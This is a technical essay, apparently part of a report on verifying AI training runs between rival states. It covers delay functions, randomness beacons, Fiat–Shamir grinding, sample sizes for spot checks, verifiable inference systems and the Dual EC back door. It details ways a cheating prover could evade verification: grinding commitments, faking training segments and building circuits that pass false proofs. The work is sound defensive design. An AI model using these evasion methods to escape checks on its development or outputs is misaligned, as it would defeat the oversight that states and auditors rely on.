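For a small example, take N = 77, x = 2 and T = 10. The remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so y = 16. (They repeat this soon only because 77 is tiny.)

Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can use a shortcut. Mondal, Rooparaghunath and Gupta (2023) write out the general case in *Poster*. Subtracting multiples of (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 from the exponent does not change the remainder. The exponent here is 2^10 = 1,024, which leaves 4 when divided by 60, so y is 2^4 = 16. With a 2,048-bit modulus, the shortcut replaces a trillion squarings with a few thousand multiplications.

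The number 60 is the order of the group, which is how many numbers below 77 share no factor with 77. Repeated squaring is slow only for people who don't know the order. Boneh, Bünz and Fisch explain in *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation* that finding the order is as hard as factoring N. They also cite a proof that any speed-up using only general arithmetic would be equivalent to factoring. The proof doesn't rule out a speed-up that exploits how computers write numbers down.

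### Checking the result quickly

Wesolowski (2018), in *Efficient verifiable delay functions*, found a way to check y without repeating the squarings. It uses long division:

1. The evaluator (whoever did the squarings) announces y, and the checker replies with a random prime ℓ.
2. The evaluator divides 2^T by ℓ, which gives a quotient q and a remainder r, and sends π = x^q.
3. The checker works out r, which is quick, and accepts if π^ℓ × x^r equals y.

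If ℓ is 7 in the small example, then 1,024 = 146 × 7 + 2. The evaluator sends the remainder of 2^146, which is 53. The checker raises 53 to the seventh power, which leaves a remainder of 4, then multiplies by 2² to get 16, the correct result. To pass with a false y, an evaluator would need to find the ℓ-th root of its own error for a prime it could not predict. Nobody knows how to do this in general without knowing the order of the group.

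Pietrzak (2018) instead halves the problem repeatedly. The evaluator sends the halfway value v and must show that x leads to v in T/2 squarings and that v leads to y in another T/2. The checker picks a random number r and merges the two claims into the single claim that x^r × v leads to v^r × y in T/2 squarings. After about 40 rounds, a claim about a trillion squarings has shrunk to a claim about one squaring, which the checker can do itself.

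With a 2,048-bit modulus, Wesolowski's proof is 256 bytes and Pietrzak's is about 10 kilobytes. Pietrzak's is much quicker to produce, taking about 1/8,000 of the time the squarings take.

Evaluators usually compute the checker's random choice by hashing their own claim, so the two don't need to exchange messages. Boneh and colleagues show that this can make Wesolowski's proof vulnerable to attack. If the hash picks from 2^128 primes, a dishonest evaluator can try slightly different false results until it gets a prime that lets one pass. That takes about 2^64 attempts, which a state could carry out. Picking from 2^256 primes makes the attack infeasible.

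### Unicorn and Bicorn

Lenstra and Wesolowski (2015), in *A random zoo*, proposed a draw of this kind under the name unicorn. For the record of 1,000 segments, it could work like this:

1. The prover hands over its Merkle root before noon.
2. Between noon and 12:10, each state openly publishes a random 256-bit number.
3. At 12:10, both states hash the two numbers and the root together to get x.
4. Both run the delay function on x and hash the result to get the challenge.

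The states publish their numbers openly, so neither has a hidden number it could refuse to reveal. A state can still publish nothing in step 2, but it doesn't know which draw it is avoiding, so the two states can open a new window. They should not go ahead with only one number, because if only the prover contributed, it could finish its record, spend a few days trying different numbers, and hand over the root only once it had found a number with a favourable draw.

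Neutral countries or members of the public can also contribute, since one honestly chosen number is enough. In a large group, people may worry that the organiser left their number out. *Cornucopia* (Christ, Choi and Bonneau) extends unicorn so that each participant can efficiently check that their number was included.

Unicorn needs the slow calculation every time. Choi, Arun and colleagues, in *Bicorn*, avoid it when everyone cooperates. The group first agrees on a number g and computes h = g^(2^T), which it has to do only once. After that, each draw works as follows:

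1. Each participant picks a secret exponent a and publishes c = g^a before the deadline.
2. After the deadline, the participants reveal their exponents.
3. If all of them do, anyone can quickly compute h^a for each participant and multiply the results together.
4. If someone stays silent, the others multiply all the published values c together and square the product T times.

Squaring g^a T times gives h^a, so both routes produce the same number. A silent participant can make the others wait two hours but cannot change the draw. The delay replaces Blum's judge, who would order a party to finish.

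In the basic version, the last participant to publish can choose a c that cancels out everyone else's and forces a result it has prepared. One remedy from Choi, Arun and colleagues is for everyone to publish a hash of c beforehand. They see no way to stop a participant from learning the draw early. A participant that stays silent after everyone else has revealed their c can take the fast route in private, and so knows the draw up to two hours before the others do.

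### How long the delay has to be

The two states set the delay by timing the function on an agreed reference machine. Suppose it takes that machine a time D, and a cheater has a machine that is A times faster. The cheater can't start until it has seen the other side's number, which may be as soon as the window opens. It has to finish before the window closes, after a time W. The draw is safe if the cheater's computing time, D/A, is longer than W, so the condition is

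D > A × W

With a ten-minute window and a cheater who can compute the delay function ten times faster, the delay has to be more than 100 minutes. A two-hour delay would take this cheater 12 minutes, two minutes longer than the window.

| Cheater's speed-up | Delay must exceed, with a 1-minute window | With a 10-minute window | With a 1-hour window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
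| 10 | 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 10 hours |
| 50 | 50 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes | 50 hours |
| 100 | 100 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes | 100 hours |

If the delay is too short, unicorn gives little protection. With a 90-minute delay, a machine ten times as fast finishes in nine minutes. The prover could run 100 such machines side by side, each testing a different number, and publish the number with the best draw. It would escape detection about 99% of the time, compared with 9% for a prover that uses one excuse in commit–reveal.

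An honest state can shorten the window by publishing late. If the verifier sends its number at 12:09 for a 12:10 deadline, the prover has only a minute left, so a two-hour delay function is secure unless the prover can compute it at least 120 times faster than expected. But a slow connection could make the verifier miss the deadline.

A faster machine still helps the prover after the window has closed. With a two-hour delay, a machine ten times as fast as the reference machine finishes 108 minutes before it. By then the prover can no longer change its record or the draw, but it has that much private notice of which segments the verifier will ask for.

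### Buying or hiding a faster machine

Shang and Chen (2026), in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons*, examine when an attacker would profit from buying faster hardware. In their model, an attacker earns V if it learns a beacon's value before everyone else. Its hardware is δ times faster than the honest machine and costs c per second to run. If the delay is T seconds, an attack costs cT/δ, so the delay deters the attacker if T is at least δV/c. With a threefold speed-up at 5 cents per second, protecting $100 takes a delay of 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes. In an example based on Ethereum, with cheaper hardware and $10,000 at stake, the delay would have to be 629 days. Shang and Chen conclude that the delays of a few seconds proposed for blockchains are often too short.

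The formula assumes that an attacker profits just by finishing before the honest machine. That assumption doesn't fit a treaty, where a prover that wants to change the draw has to finish before the window closes. If its machines are too slow for that, it doesn't matter how much it would spend on running them. Applying the formula to a treaty would also give impractical delays, such as about 1,900 years for the 5-cent hardware if a forbidden model is worth $1 billion to a state.

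The two states therefore need to estimate A, which is difficult because a rival can keep its best chip secret. Shang and Chen put the speed-up from specialised hardware at 2 to 10 times a naive implementation. If the reference machine is an ordinary computer, a rival's chip may use up the whole of a tenfold margin, so the reference machine should be the fastest chip that both sides can buy. Even that chip may be slower than the best possible design. The company Supranational built a VDF chip that does a 256-bit multiplication in 0.9 billionths of a second, and its engineers thought a more expensive design could be up to three times faster.

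### How mathematicians sped up MinRoot

That chip was for MinRoot, a VDF that Ethereum planned to use to protect its RANDAO draw. In each round, MinRoot takes a fifth root modulo a known 256-bit prime. The usual method of computing that root needs about 254 squarings in a row. MinRoot's designers claimed that even 2^128 processors could not make the function more than twice as fast.

*Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker with many processors can compute a fifth root in far fewer sequential steps than the 254 squarings assumed necessary. The attack uses the fact that the root of a product is the product of the roots. The attacker first prepares a table of the fifth roots of small primes. Given a new number, the processors multiply it by different random numbers with known fifth roots until one of them gets a product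 that splits entirely into small primes. That processor looks up the primes' roots, multiplies them and divides out the root of its random number.

| Processors | Speed-up of each root |
| --- | --- |
| 34 million | 3.7 |
| 540 million | 20 |
| 25 quadrillion | 42 |

These figures leave out communication time, although the processors have to exchange results after every round. Supranational's chip completes a round in 230 billionths of a second. An attacking machine twice as fast would have to fit into a sphere 35 metres across, because light travels no further in half that time. Biryukov and colleagues doubt that anyone could build the larger versions. They assume one watt per processor, so the 20-fold attack would use about 540 megawatts. But a state with large AI data centres could supply that much power, so the main obstacle would be wiring the processors together.

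Ethereum put its VDF plans on hold. The attack also works on two other VDFs, Veedo and Sloth++, and undermines the slow function in the original unicorn, because all three compute roots modulo a known prime. Repeated squaring resists the attack better, since each step is already a single multiplication. For 256-bit primes, Biryukov and colleagues found a way to do 16 squarings in the time normally needed for 14, but it requires 2^48 processors and a prohibitive amount of memory.

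MinRoot's failure is still a reason to be cautious about newer designs. Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues (2023), in *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, point out that cryptographers have decades of experience attacking hash functions, but have few tested designs for verifiable delay functions (VDFs) and few standard attacks to try on them.

### Who knows the factors

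A state that knows the factors of N can compute the draw at once, without a fast chip. With Wesolowski's proof, it can also make a false result pass the check. Pietrzak's proof can prevent this if N is the product of two primes of a special kind, but the state can still predict the draw. The other state can also expose a false result by doing the squarings itself.

Neither state can therefore let the other generate the only modulus. They could generate one jointly, using a protocol that hides the factors from both, but Biryukov and colleagues report that this has proved challenging and error-prone. They could also use a random public number as the modulus, but it would have to be enormous to ensure that nobody could factor it. Boneh and colleagues call this impractical, partly because parallel computers can speed up arithmetic on such large numbers too much.

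Class groups, a different number system, avoid the problem because each can be defined from a public prime alone, so nobody needs to know a secret. Bonneau notes that the Chia blockchain has used them since 2021. Mathematicians have studied them less for this purpose, and some primes are known to give weak groups.

Two states may find it simplest to use two moduli. In a related design by Mondal and colleagues, every participant generates its own modulus. Suppose the United States supplies one modulus and China the other. Both states run x through the delay function for each modulus and hash the two results together. Each state has a shortcut for its own modulus but must do every squaring for its rival's, so neither knows the draw early. Each also has good reason to choose a strong modulus, because a weak one would help only the other side.

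In September 2026, PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an AI model had helped to factor an 896-bit number. In November, according to Digg, Google DeepMind announced AI-assisted work on weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA, one of which concerns factoring such keys in bulk. By the standard estimate for the best general method, a 1,024-bit modulus takes only about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, so it is too short for a treaty. A 2,048-bit modulus takes tens of billions of times as much work as an 896-bit one.

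These results don't speed up the squarings for someone who lacks the factors, and they don't affect class groups. Factoring a modulus later also can't change a completed draw. The two states can therefore publish new moduli on the morning of each draw, so that a rival has hours to factor them instead of years. That would also keep a long-lived treaty from depending on a single modulus.

### Using a delay in an inspection

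Two states may not need a verifiable delay function, because each can run a computer for two hours to compute the result itself. They could instead use a chain of hashes, in which the computer hashes x, then hashes the result, and so on. Unlike repeated squaring with an RSA modulus, a hash chain has no secret factors that someone could steal. A large quantum computer would break both the RSA and class-group versions of repeated squaring, but Boneh and colleagues consider designs based on repeated hashing plausibly safe.

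A chain is harder to check, however. Guan, Riazanov and Yuan (2025) proved in *Breaking Verifiable Delay Functions in the Random Oracle Model* that an idealised hash function alone cannot provide a VDF. But if the states published 1,000 intermediate values from a two-hour chain, an outsider with 1,000 processors could re-run all the stretches between them in parallel, in about seven seconds.

An inspection can also use a much longer delay than a blockchain can. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, whereas the inspection of a 100-day training run can easily wait another day for its draw. With a ten-minute window, a 24-hour delay withstands any speed-up below 144-fold, more than three times the largest that Biryukov and colleagues calculated for MinRoot. But a longer delay gives a state with faster machines more private notice. If its machines ran at ten times the reference speed, it would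 know the draw 21.6 hours early.

Because nobody can rule out a secret speed-up, it is safer to add the delay to the draw in which the prover reveals first. The verifier then has ten minutes to reveal its number, and both states run the combined number through the delay function. The prover still can't bias the draw, however fast its machines are, so the delay only has to stop the verifier from vetoing a result it dislikes. If the delay fails, the verifier has only the small advantage it would have had without it.

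The verifier can no longer have a week to deliver its number, because a week-long window would need a delay of more than ten weeks to withstand a tenfold speed-up. If the verifier's connection fails during the ten-minute window, the two states should start again with new numbers. Restarting is harmless as long as the verifier cannot yet know the draw.

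## Challenges computed from the prover's own commitment

Every draw so far has needed an outside input, such as a beacon value, a number from the other state or a dice roll. The prover can also produce the challenge alone, by hashing its own Merkle root. Nobody has to wait for a beacon or answer a message, and no party reveals last. But with a sample of 29 segments, this method gives almost no protection against a cheating prover.

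### Replacing the verifier with a hash

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced the idea in 1986 for proofs of identity. In many such proofs, the prover commits to something, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover answers it. In the Fiat–Shamir version, the prover hashes its commitment and uses the result as the challenge. For a training record, it would work like this:

1. The prover builds its Merkle root.
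2. It hashes the root together with the selection rule and a description of the training run.
3. The selection rule turns this hash into 29 segment numbers.
4. The prover opens those segments. Anyone who has the root can repeat steps 2 and 3 to confirm that they are the right ones.

A third country could recheck the selection years later without relying on a clock, a receipt or a beacon's operator. The verifier also has no part in the draw, so it can't steer the sample towards segments that contain valuable secrets.

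The security argument treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealized function that returns a fresh random value for each new input and the same value whenever that input is repeated. Nobody can predict the output for an input without trying it, but the prover can try as many inputs as it likes and publish only the one whose output suits it.

### Trying until the draw is favourable

Cryptographers call this grinding. If a record escapes one draw with probability q, the prover needs 1/q attempts on average. If each attempt costs c, the expected cost of escaping is

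c/q ≈ c/(1 − s)^k

where s is the faked share of the record and k is the number of segments drawn. In the running example q is 4.5%, so the prover needs about 22 attempts.

The prover needs to change only one bit for each attempt. It already mixes a random value into each entry's hash to hide the contents, so it can change that value, recompute the ten hashes between the entry and the root, and work out the new draw. Each attempt takes about a dozen short hashes, and a laptop can make 22 attempts in less than a millisecond. Banning the random values would not help, because a prover that invents checkpoints can change the last digit of an invented weight instead.

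With a million attempts, which take a few seconds, the prover could fake about 37% of the 1,000 segments and still find a draw that misses every fake. With a trillion, it could fake about 61%. The verifier doesn't see failed attempts at grinding, whereas in a joint draw it notices each time the prover claims a power cut.

Full cryptographic proofs resist grinding much better, because a false proof has a tiny chance of passing each challenge. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system for proving that a company ran the language model it advertises. The system is designed to withstand 2^64 attempts over the lifetime of the service, so the probability that any given algebraic step misses an error must be at most 2^-106.

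These proofs usually involve many challenges in a row, and Song warns against counting the prover's attempts only at the first. A prover could find a favourable first challenge and then use its remaining attempts on a later one, so every step has to withstand the full number of attempts. A spot check with re-runs has only one challenge, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

### How large the sample would have to be

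Cryptographers usually consider an attack infeasible if it takes about 2^128 attempts. Bitcoin's miners together compute roughly 10^21 hashes a second, so 2^128 hashes would take them about 11 billion years.

To make the prover need that many attempts on average, the verifier has to reduce the escape probability of a single draw to 2^-128. This requires (1 − s)^k ≤ 2^-128, and taking logarithms gives

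k ≥ 128 / −log₂(1 − s)

The verifier has to draw 843 segments if a tenth of the record is fake (−log₂(0.9) is about 0.152), and 1,730 if a twentieth is fake.

| Average attempts the prover needs | Draws if 10% is fake | Draws if 5% is fake | Draws if 1% is fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2^40 | 264 | 541 | 2,759 |
| 2^64 | 422 | 865 | 4,414 |
| 2^128 | 843 | 1,730 | 8,828 |

These numbers are for long records. With exactly 1,000 segments, each draw noticeably shrinks the pool of unchecked segments, so 559 draws are enough to catch at least one of 100 fakes with the same certainty. But the verifier would then have to repeat more than half of the training. With 50 fakes, it would need 810 draws.

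If the record had 100,000 segments, 843 draws would cover only 0.84% of the training. In a 100-day run, each segment would last 86 seconds. The prover would have to keep 100,000 checkpoints, which at a terabyte each would take up 100 petabytes. Storing them would cost about €1.8 million at the hard-drive prices that Cankaya and colleagues assumed for their network taps.

Even this sample protects only against a prover that fakes at least a tenth of the record. If the prover fakes 1%, a single draw of 843 segments catches it 99.98% of the time, which would be excellent if the challenge came from outside. But a prover that computes its own challenge needs only about 4,800 attempts on average to avoid detection, and it can make them in a fraction of a second.

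Song's formula is similar but has a less demanding target. The prover's overall chance of success must be at most 2^-40, even after 2^64 attempts. The system samples from three pools, two for the model's computation and one for the choice of words. To catch a prover that falsifies at least half of a pool, it needs 105 samples from each, or 315 in total. To catch one that falsifies at least a tenth, it needs 2,073 in total. A small model with 0.6 billion weights generated an answer in about four seconds, and the proof for that answer, with 315 samples, took 65 minutes.

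### Grinding measured in "Seal, Then Sample"

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured grinding on a working system. They check a language model's answers instead of its training, but the order of the steps is the same:

1. The prover runs the model and divides the computation into chunks, about two per layer.
2. It commits to the numbers that pass from each chunk to the next. Neighbouring chunks share a commitment, so the prover can't alter the numbers between them.
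3. The system hashes all the commitments and derives from the result which chunks to check.
4. The prover supplies a cryptographic proof for each of these chunks. It also has to prove the first and last chunks every time, because they tie the computation to the question and the answer.

Their largest test used a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, which gave 163 chunks. The system drew three of the 161 chunks between the first and the last, so a single false chunk among them had a 1.9% chance (3/161) of being drawn. Committing and proving took 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. If the system drew 20 chunks, the chance of drawing a single false chunk would be 12.4%, and the chance of drawing at least one of eight false chunks would be about 66%.

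Lim and Yong tested grinding on GPT-2, a much smaller model. The attacker invented the numbers at one boundary, which made two of the 25 eligible chunks false, and then committed to new numbers until the draw missed both. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop because the attacker did not have to run the model again. With three chunks drawn, the attacker needed 1.35 attempts on average over 200 trials, and at most five. With ten chunks drawn, the attacker needed three on average and at most 16. The formula 1/q predicts averages of 1.30 and 2.86.

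For the 70-billion-weight model, the paper calculates that an attacker with one false chunk needs only 1.02 attempts on average, because an honest draw of three chunks misses the false one 98% of the time. An outside challenge would miss it just as often for a single answer. If the prover repeated the same fault, however, 160 independent audits with outside challenges would have a 95% chance of catching it, while a prover that can grind each draw would escape all 160.

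Lim and Yong therefore require an outside challenge wherever the prover might adapt to the draw, under these conditions:

- The auditor gives each audit an identifier tied to the model, the question, the claimed answer and the sampling policy.
- A service that both sides can authenticate records exactly one set of commitments for that identifier, before any challenge is available.
- The auditor then supplies a fresh random number, or both sides use a beacon round named in advance.
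- The prover can't get another draw for the same answer by trying again or opening a new session.
- The auditor checks the recorded order itself, without relying on the prover's account.

These conditions amount to a rule of one commitment per obligation. Lim and Yong add that a timestamp on the beacon value alone does not show when the prover's commitments became binding. Their software accepts an outside challenge, but its users must provide the registration service, prevent duplicate commitments and connect a beacon. Their speed tests used challenges that the prover could grind.

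### The last node to post in VeriLLM

When several parties commit at once, they could hash all their commitments together in the hope that none of them controls the result. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which independent computers, called nodes, run language models for pay and other nodes recheck the results. Each checking node commits to its intermediate results with a Merkle root. In the paper's security analysis, a hash of all the roots determines which results the nodes have to open. Wang and colleagues argue that no participant can predict which results these will be when it commits.

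The last node to post its root can already see the others, so it can calculate which positions would be checked for any root it might post. If it has faked a tenth of its results and must open 29 results, it needs about 21 attempts to find a root for which none of the opened results is fake. Earlier nodes can't do this because they don't know which roots will follow.

In the paper's description of the protocol, a scheduler, which assigns the work, instead calculates the positions from the posted roots with a verifiable random function. Computing this function requires a secret key, but anyone can check the result. The last node can't grind alone because it doesn't have the key, but a dishonest scheduler could grind for it and tell it which root to post. Wang and colleagues count a dishonest scheduler among the attackers their design has to withstand.

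Two states that inspect each other would face the same problem if they computed the challenge by hashing their two roots together. The state that delivered its root second could try many different roots until one produced a challenge it liked. Exchanging hashes of the roots first would prevent this, but the last state to reveal its root could again block the draw by withholding it if it disliked the result.

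### A training seed computed from the data

Choi and colleagues use a related construction to fix the conditions of the training itself. The prover hashes each of its data points, d₁ to dₐ, and then hashes the results together with a number r:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

A public generator turns this seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing one bit of one document changes both completely. A forger therefore can't start from weights close to the finished model. It also can't design data to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it has to choose the data before it knows the starting weights.

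The prover chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that honest developers can repeat an experiment with different seeds. A dishonest developer can therefore choose from about 4.3 billion seeds. Suppose it wants three particular documents to fall in three particular segments out of 1,000. Each document has a one in 1,000 chance of landing in the right segment, so all three do so for about one seed in a billion, and about four of the available seeds will work. The prover can also get more seeds by adding a space to one document, so the 32-bit limit is not firm.

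Choi and colleagues rely on successful forgeries being far rarer than this. To pass off a false dataset as the source of an existing model, the prover needs starting weights from which honest training on the false data leads to that model. Choi and colleagues argue informally that almost no seed will produce such weights. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of only 100 units has about 10^158 possible orders, and random starting weights are equally likely to lead to any of them. If the resulting sets of weights lie far apart, the chance of ending near one particular set is tiny, even after trying a few billion seeds.

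They have not proved that the sets lie far apart. The argument fails for linear models, where training leads to almost the same weights from any starting point, and they leave the exact conditions to future work. The verifier also needs evidence that the prover used the declared order. Models temporarily fit their most recent training data better than the rest, so the verifier can check the order by testing each checkpoint on a small sample of documents.

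The seed can't double as the challenge for a spot check, because the prover knows it before training starts.

### What the hash must include

The prover in a Fiat–Shamir proof can see the challenge and then change anything that was left out of the hash. In 2012, Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi distinguished a strong version, which hashes both the commitment and the statement to be proved, from a weak version, which hashes only the commitment. The online voting system Helios used the weak version, and they found that because of this, dishonest participants could in some circumstances make the count run forever or alter the result.

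Programmers have repeated the mistake many times. In 2022, the security company Trail of Bits reported it in several open-source proof libraries, under the name Frozen Heart. In 2025, developers of the Solana blockchain dealt with two flaws in a program that checks proofs about confidential token transfers. The first flaw left parts of the proof out of the hash, so an attacker could have created unlimited tokens or withdrawn other people's. The second left out a value that the prover supplied. The developers knew of no theft through either flaw.

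A valid proof can also belong to a different request or model. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studies proofs that a company computed a score with a particular reward model, a model that rates other models' answers. In a test on two small models, an ordinary proof of the computation remained valid after six kinds of substitution in the accompanying details. *VRMaaS* therefore ties each proof to the request, the model's weights, the numerical settings and the version of the checking software.

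The challenge for a training record should likewise depend not only on the Merkle root but also on the identity of the run, the period it covers, the number of segments, the selection rule and the tolerance for the re-runs. Otherwise a prover could present one record for two obligations, or argue for a looser tolerance once it knew which segments the verifier would re-run.

### False proofs for specially built programs

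In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov published an attack on proofs based on the GKR protocol, which shows that a circuit (a program written as layers of additions and multiplications) produced a certain output. The attack works even if the hash includes everything it should. According to the summary in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026), for every hash function there is a circuit whose Fiat–Shamir proof can pass even though the statement is false.

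The attack is possible because a real hash function, unlike a random oracle, is a short program. The circuit can run this program, compute the challenge that its own proof will face, and make its errors cancel out at that point. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov also showed how to make such a circuit compute the same outputs as one without the attack, so running the circuit on test inputs would not expose it.

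The attacker has to design the program, so the attack does not break proofs about programs that someone else has chosen. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the situations the attack covers "still highly contrived" but says it rules out a general proof of security for the method. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, has since extended the result to R1CS, another common way of writing programs for such proofs. The GKR study gives a computer-checked security proof only for the interactive version, in which the challenges are truly random.

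Under a treaty, a program designed by the attacker is plausible, because the prover normally writes the training code. If the states relied on full Fiat–Shamir proofs of training, the verifier would have to fix the program or examine its code closely. Spot checks by re-running do not have this weakness, because the verifier repeats the computation instead of checking equations about it. Grinding is the more immediate danger for spot checks.

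### Protecting the draw against grinding

Making each attempt more expensive, for example with a deliberately slow hash function, can deter grinding, but it also makes honest checks more expensive. A cheat in the running example pays for only 22 attempts on average, compared with one for an honest prover. If a forbidden model is worth $1 billion to a state, each attempt would have to cost about $45 million to make grinding unprofitable, and so would every honest check. Adding a delay function is even less effective, because the prover can make many attempts in parallel.

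Larger samples are a better use of the verifier's money. Raising the sample from 29 to 58 segments doubles the work of re-running them, while it raises the average number of attempts a cheating prover needs from 22 to about 550. But each attempt takes only a few millionths of a second, so the verifier would still need to sample hundreds of segments. It could instead demand a proof of every step, which would leave the prover no sample to manipulate. On a model with 1.1 billion weights, Lim and Yong needed about 21 minutes to prove all 47 chunks of an answer, compared with under five minutes for seven. Proving a whole training run would take far more computation.

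For a sample of 29, the simplest remedy is to go back to using a beacon and hash its later value together with the root. This brings the escape probability back to 4.5%, and the only drawback is the inconvenience of needing an outside source.

Song offers a similar option. The prover sends a hash of its record, and the client stores the hash before releasing an unpredictable number that determines the sample. In this mode the system draws 51 samples from each pool instead of 105. Part of this reduction comes from accepting a higher risk, since keeping the original risk would take 71 samples. Song still allows for 2^30 attempts in this mode.

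Hashing in the root also gives some protection if the beacon fails. The draw depends on the root as well, so a prover that has stolen the beacon value in advance still has to try different roots until it gets a draw that misses its false records. Against a sample of 29, this takes only about 22 attempts.

Two states that doubt their beacon could therefore combine it with a sample of 843 segments from a record of 100,000. If the beacon value stays secret until the agreed time, a prover that fakes 1% of the record has only a one in 4,800 chance of escaping detection. If the value leaks early, that prover can keep trying new commitments until the sample misses every faked segment, but a prover that fakes 10% of the record would still need about 2^128 attempts.

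## Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard generator its designer could predict

A verifier can also draw the segments privately. After the prover has committed, the verifier's own computer picks 29 of the 1,000 segments, and the verifier announces the list. This needs no beacon and no number from the prover, and the prover can't grind because the draw doesn't depend on its Merkle root. However, the prover has to accept that the verifier may have chosen the segments on purpose, which a company might tolerate from its own government more readily than a state would from a rival. For the verifier, the risk is that someone else can predict its computer's output, in which case the draw isn't secret.

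Most computers get random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into as many random-looking bits as the user needs. Its internal state determines its output, so anyone who learns the state can calculate all later output. From 2006 until 2013, NIST recommended a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, whose designer could have kept a key for recovering that state.

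### How the key works

Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, uses points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy a particular equation. In the usual version, x and y are each 256 bits long. A fixed rule adds any two points to give a third, and adding s copies of a point P gives the point sP. Computers can calculate sP quickly even when s is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to work out s from P and sP.

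The standard specifies two points, P and Q. The generator's state is a number s, and each block of output takes three steps:

1. Compute sP. Its x-coordinate is the new state, t.
2. Compute tQ and take its x-coordinate.
3. Drop the first 16 bits and release the other 240 bits (30 bytes).

Someone who sees the output can't normally work out t. But for any two such points on this curve, there is a number d for which P = dQ. Anyone who knows d can multiply the point behind the output by it:

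d × tQ = t × dQ = tP

The x-coordinate of tP is the generator's next state. The holder of d therefore doesn't need t at all.

The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 gives a small example. Let Q be (5, 1) and P be 3Q, which is (10, 6), so d is 3. If t is 2, the generator computes 2Q, which is (6, 3), and releases 6. The attacker uses the 6 to find the point (6, 3) and triples it to get (16, 13), so the next state is 16 and the next output is 10, the x-coordinate of 16Q.

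The real generator drops 16 bits, so the attacker has to guess them:

1. It tries all 2^16 (65,536) possibilities for the missing bits.
2. It uses the curve's equation to find a y for each x. About half the candidates have none, which leaves about 32,768 points.
3. It multiplies each point by d to get a candidate for the next state.
4. It calculates the next output from each candidate and compares it with what the generator actually releases.

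In *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, Shumow and Ferguson tested this with a Q they chose themselves. Two bytes beyond the first block were enough to identify the generator's state in every experiment.

### From standard to withdrawal

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, trace the generator's history through emails, drafts and patent files. In October 2004, while the standard was still a draft, John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone with that private key can calculate d. Johnson added that Q could also be generated another way, but that the "NSA kyboshed this idea". The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones.

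Two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom described the back door, and ways to prevent it, in a patent application in January 2005. NIST nevertheless published the standard in June 2006. An appendix explained how users could generate their own points, but products had to use the official points to pass government certification.

Shumow and Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, made the problem widely known at a conference in August 2007. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. They suggested dropping about half of each output block instead of only 16 bits, and generating a random Q for each copy of the generator. NIST kept the algorithm, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers.

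In September 2013, the *New York Times* reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST (2013) acknowledged that the standard did not explain where its default points came from, and advised people to stop using Dual EC. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in its software. RSA's chairman later said that using it as a default had helped the company meet government certification requirements.

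NIST (2014) removed Dual EC from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. It also began a review of how it develops cryptographic standards and asked its main advisory committee to examine the process.

The mathematics proves that d exists and that anyone who has it can predict the output, but not that the NSA kept it. The evidence that it did comes from Johnson's email, the press reports about the memos and the payment, and the agency's later behaviour. In 2008, for example, an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal for internet connections to send more random bytes openly. Bernstein and colleagues calculate that this would have cut an attacker's work from about 2^31 steps to 2^15, and they find the official reason for the proposal unconvincing. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, has said that the agency wanted the algorithm in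 the standard so that the agency itself could use it.

This evidence makes a deliberate back door likely. Even without this evidence, a rival state would have reason to reject the generator, because the NSA cannot prove that it threw d away.

### Testing the back door on real software

TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, is an attractive target because servers send some random bytes openly and then use the same generator to make secret keys. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues attacked four widely used TLS libraries in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014). They didn't know the official d, so they replaced the points with their own.

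| Library | Useful output visible to the attacker | Longest attack on 16 processors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RSA BSAFE for C | 31–60 bytes | 2.4 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 28 bytes | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | 28 bytes | 63 minutes |
| OpenSSL, after a repair | 32 bytes | 83 minutes or more |

Two missing bytes multiply the number of guesses by 65,536. OpenSSL was harder to attack because it mixes extra input, including the time in microseconds, into the generator before each use. The attack took about a second if the attacker knew all of this input, and up to 83 minutes if the attacker had to guess the microseconds. Every further unknown bit doubled the time.

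The original OpenSSL library couldn't run Dual EC at all because of a programming error, although it had passed government certification.

### The firewalls with a different Q

Juniper Networks, an American manufacturer, sold firewalls that encrypted traffic between offices. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in the firewalls' operating system, ScreenOS. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed what had happened from dozens of versions of the software.

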